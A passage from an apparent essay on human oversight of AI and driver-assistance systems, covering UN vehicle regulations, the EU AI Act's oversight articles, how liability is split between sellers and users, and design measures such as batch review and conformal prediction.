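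Many countries outside North America apply United Nations rules for both kinds of system. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance. It leaves the driver responsible for watching the road but requires the car to check that they are, by monitoring their hands and gaze. If the driver doesn't respond to escalating warnings, the car must stop. US law has no comparable requirement. Drivers can learn to work around monitoring, though, as they did in the MIT and insurance institute study.

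Under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car monitors the road and normally gives the driver at least ten seconds' notice before it begins to stop on its own. It must also check that the driver is available to respond. A driver who misses the alert has failed in a duty, but the car still has a way to avoid a crash.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the same article, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

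These articles cover many of the same issues as the six questions, and they place the duties on the organizations that build and use the system. Sterz and colleagues, who analyzed the text shortly before its adoption, call the list in Article 14 a loose collection. For example, it requires overseers to understand a system's output but not its input. They also think the item on automation bias looks out of place, because it singles out one of many biases and leaves out exhaustion and motivation. That item also resembles a warning more than the others do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so making people aware of it probably won't either.

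The articles also won't help most of the people in this account soon. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and Article 26 doesn't apply to someone using AI for personal purposes. The law protects people from an employer's badly supervised hiring software more than it protects a customer told to supervise a company's product. That customer would have to rely on product liability law, including the EU's new directive.

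### Would lighter duties make people careless?

A seller could object that users who know they won't be blamed will stop paying attention. This is a serious worry for any duty people can perform. If courts excused lawyers who relied on AI, more lawyers would presumably skip looking up the cases it cites.

But the test excuses people only from what they can't do or can't reasonably be expected to do. Green similarly thinks that government staff should remain accountable, but less so when no one could reasonably have expected them to do the job. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. Green agrees that the users could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen a system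 that the chief himself said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Assigning people an impossible duty may also make them careless. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, found that people with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than people who had a choice. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, so it can't show that they would have tried less hard. But it suggests that telling people they are in charge does little to make them feel responsible if they can see that they aren't.

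Accountability meant to encourage people to correct an AI system can discourage them instead. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may leave a bad output alone if they don't think they can justify the override. A clinic would have this problem if it always questioned doctors who rewrote an AI draft, and only those doctors.

A second objection is that a badly supervised system may still be safer than a person alone. This can be true. Let h be the rate of crashes when people drive unaided, r the rate of failures that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and m the share of those failures that the driver misses. Leaving aside crashes that the driver causes by stepping in, the supervised car is safer if

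r × m < h

American drivers have roughly two crashes per million miles. Suppose a driving system would have 20 without supervision. The system makes driving safer only if the drivers supervising it miss fewer than 10 percent of its failures. If they miss 5 percent, one crash per million miles remains, half as many as without the system. If they miss 15 percent, three remain.

The objection can therefore justify selling a system that people supervise imperfectly, but not making the driver pay for the failures that remain. In the first case, society avoids one crash per million miles no matter who pays for the other one, and the seller is often the cheapest cost avoider for crashes caused by software. The seller also can't make the argument without knowing m, which is another reason to test the system with ordinary drivers.

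The strongest objection is that stricter duties for sellers will take useful products off the market. Suppose a seller had to pay an extra $1,000 per car for crashes that drivers now pay for. The seller could raise the price of a feature that buyers value at $8,000 and keep selling it, but would drop a feature that they value at only $500 more than it costs to build. That may be the right result if buyers don't value the feature enough to cover the harm it causes.

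This reasoning works less well when a product helps people who don't pay for it, or when the price is zero. A company that had to pay for every wrong answer from a free chatbot might stop answering medical questions, including those from people who can't afford a doctor. But if a user can look up a drug dose in a reliable reference, the duty to check it passes the test, so the company needn't pay every time someone fails to do so. The company would bear more responsibility if it knew that its chatbot often got a particular drug wrong and did nothing, or if the user was in no state to check anything.

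### Making the user's task smaller

Sellers can also change the product so that users can realistically carry a duty they couldn't before. Mitchell and colleagues write that responsibility for overseeing AI agents now falls "almost entirely on users", but that developers and employers should share it. Many of their proposals would leave users with fewer decisions to make.

Under bounded autonomy, the developer or employer decides beforehand what the agent may do alone, and the user reviews only the actions that need human judgment. Under batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. A user who would have seen 100 prompts to edit files in a project might instead see five sets of changes, and could judge each edit in context with fewer interruptions. Batch review is safe only if the changes are easy to undo. An agent can't take back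 an email it has sent to a customer, so that kind of action still needs approval first.

Asking people to review everything is a poor use of their attention, even when no prompts interrupt them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that gave them something specific to look for, such as borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. The study included only four groups and reports how people felt about each approach, not how many errors they caught.

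A system can do some of this sorting itself. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The AI's decision stands if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. People made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from the set. But with a 95 percent guarantee, up to one set in 20 leaves out the right answer, and a person limited to the set can't correct that. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as sorting photographs, than to diagnosing a blood clot.

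When an AI drafts medical messages, a clinic could ask the doctor to note the main concern before seeing the draft. A doctor who has already written "possible clot, needs to be seen today" is more likely to notice that the draft doesn't mention it. This takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer systems without such friction. The clinic could require the note only for messages that mention symptoms, and let the AI draft appointment reminders without it.

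Some errors are visible only to the seller. A single patient can't tell that a chatbot has become worse at questions about one drug, and a single driver can't tell that a software update has made a car more likely to run red lights. Gaube and colleagues call finding such patterns systemic oversight and assign it to people who can redesign or retrain the system. Users can help by reporting what they notice, which takes one tap if the seller provides a button. The seller, which can then no longer say it didn't know, has to read the reports and fix the problem.
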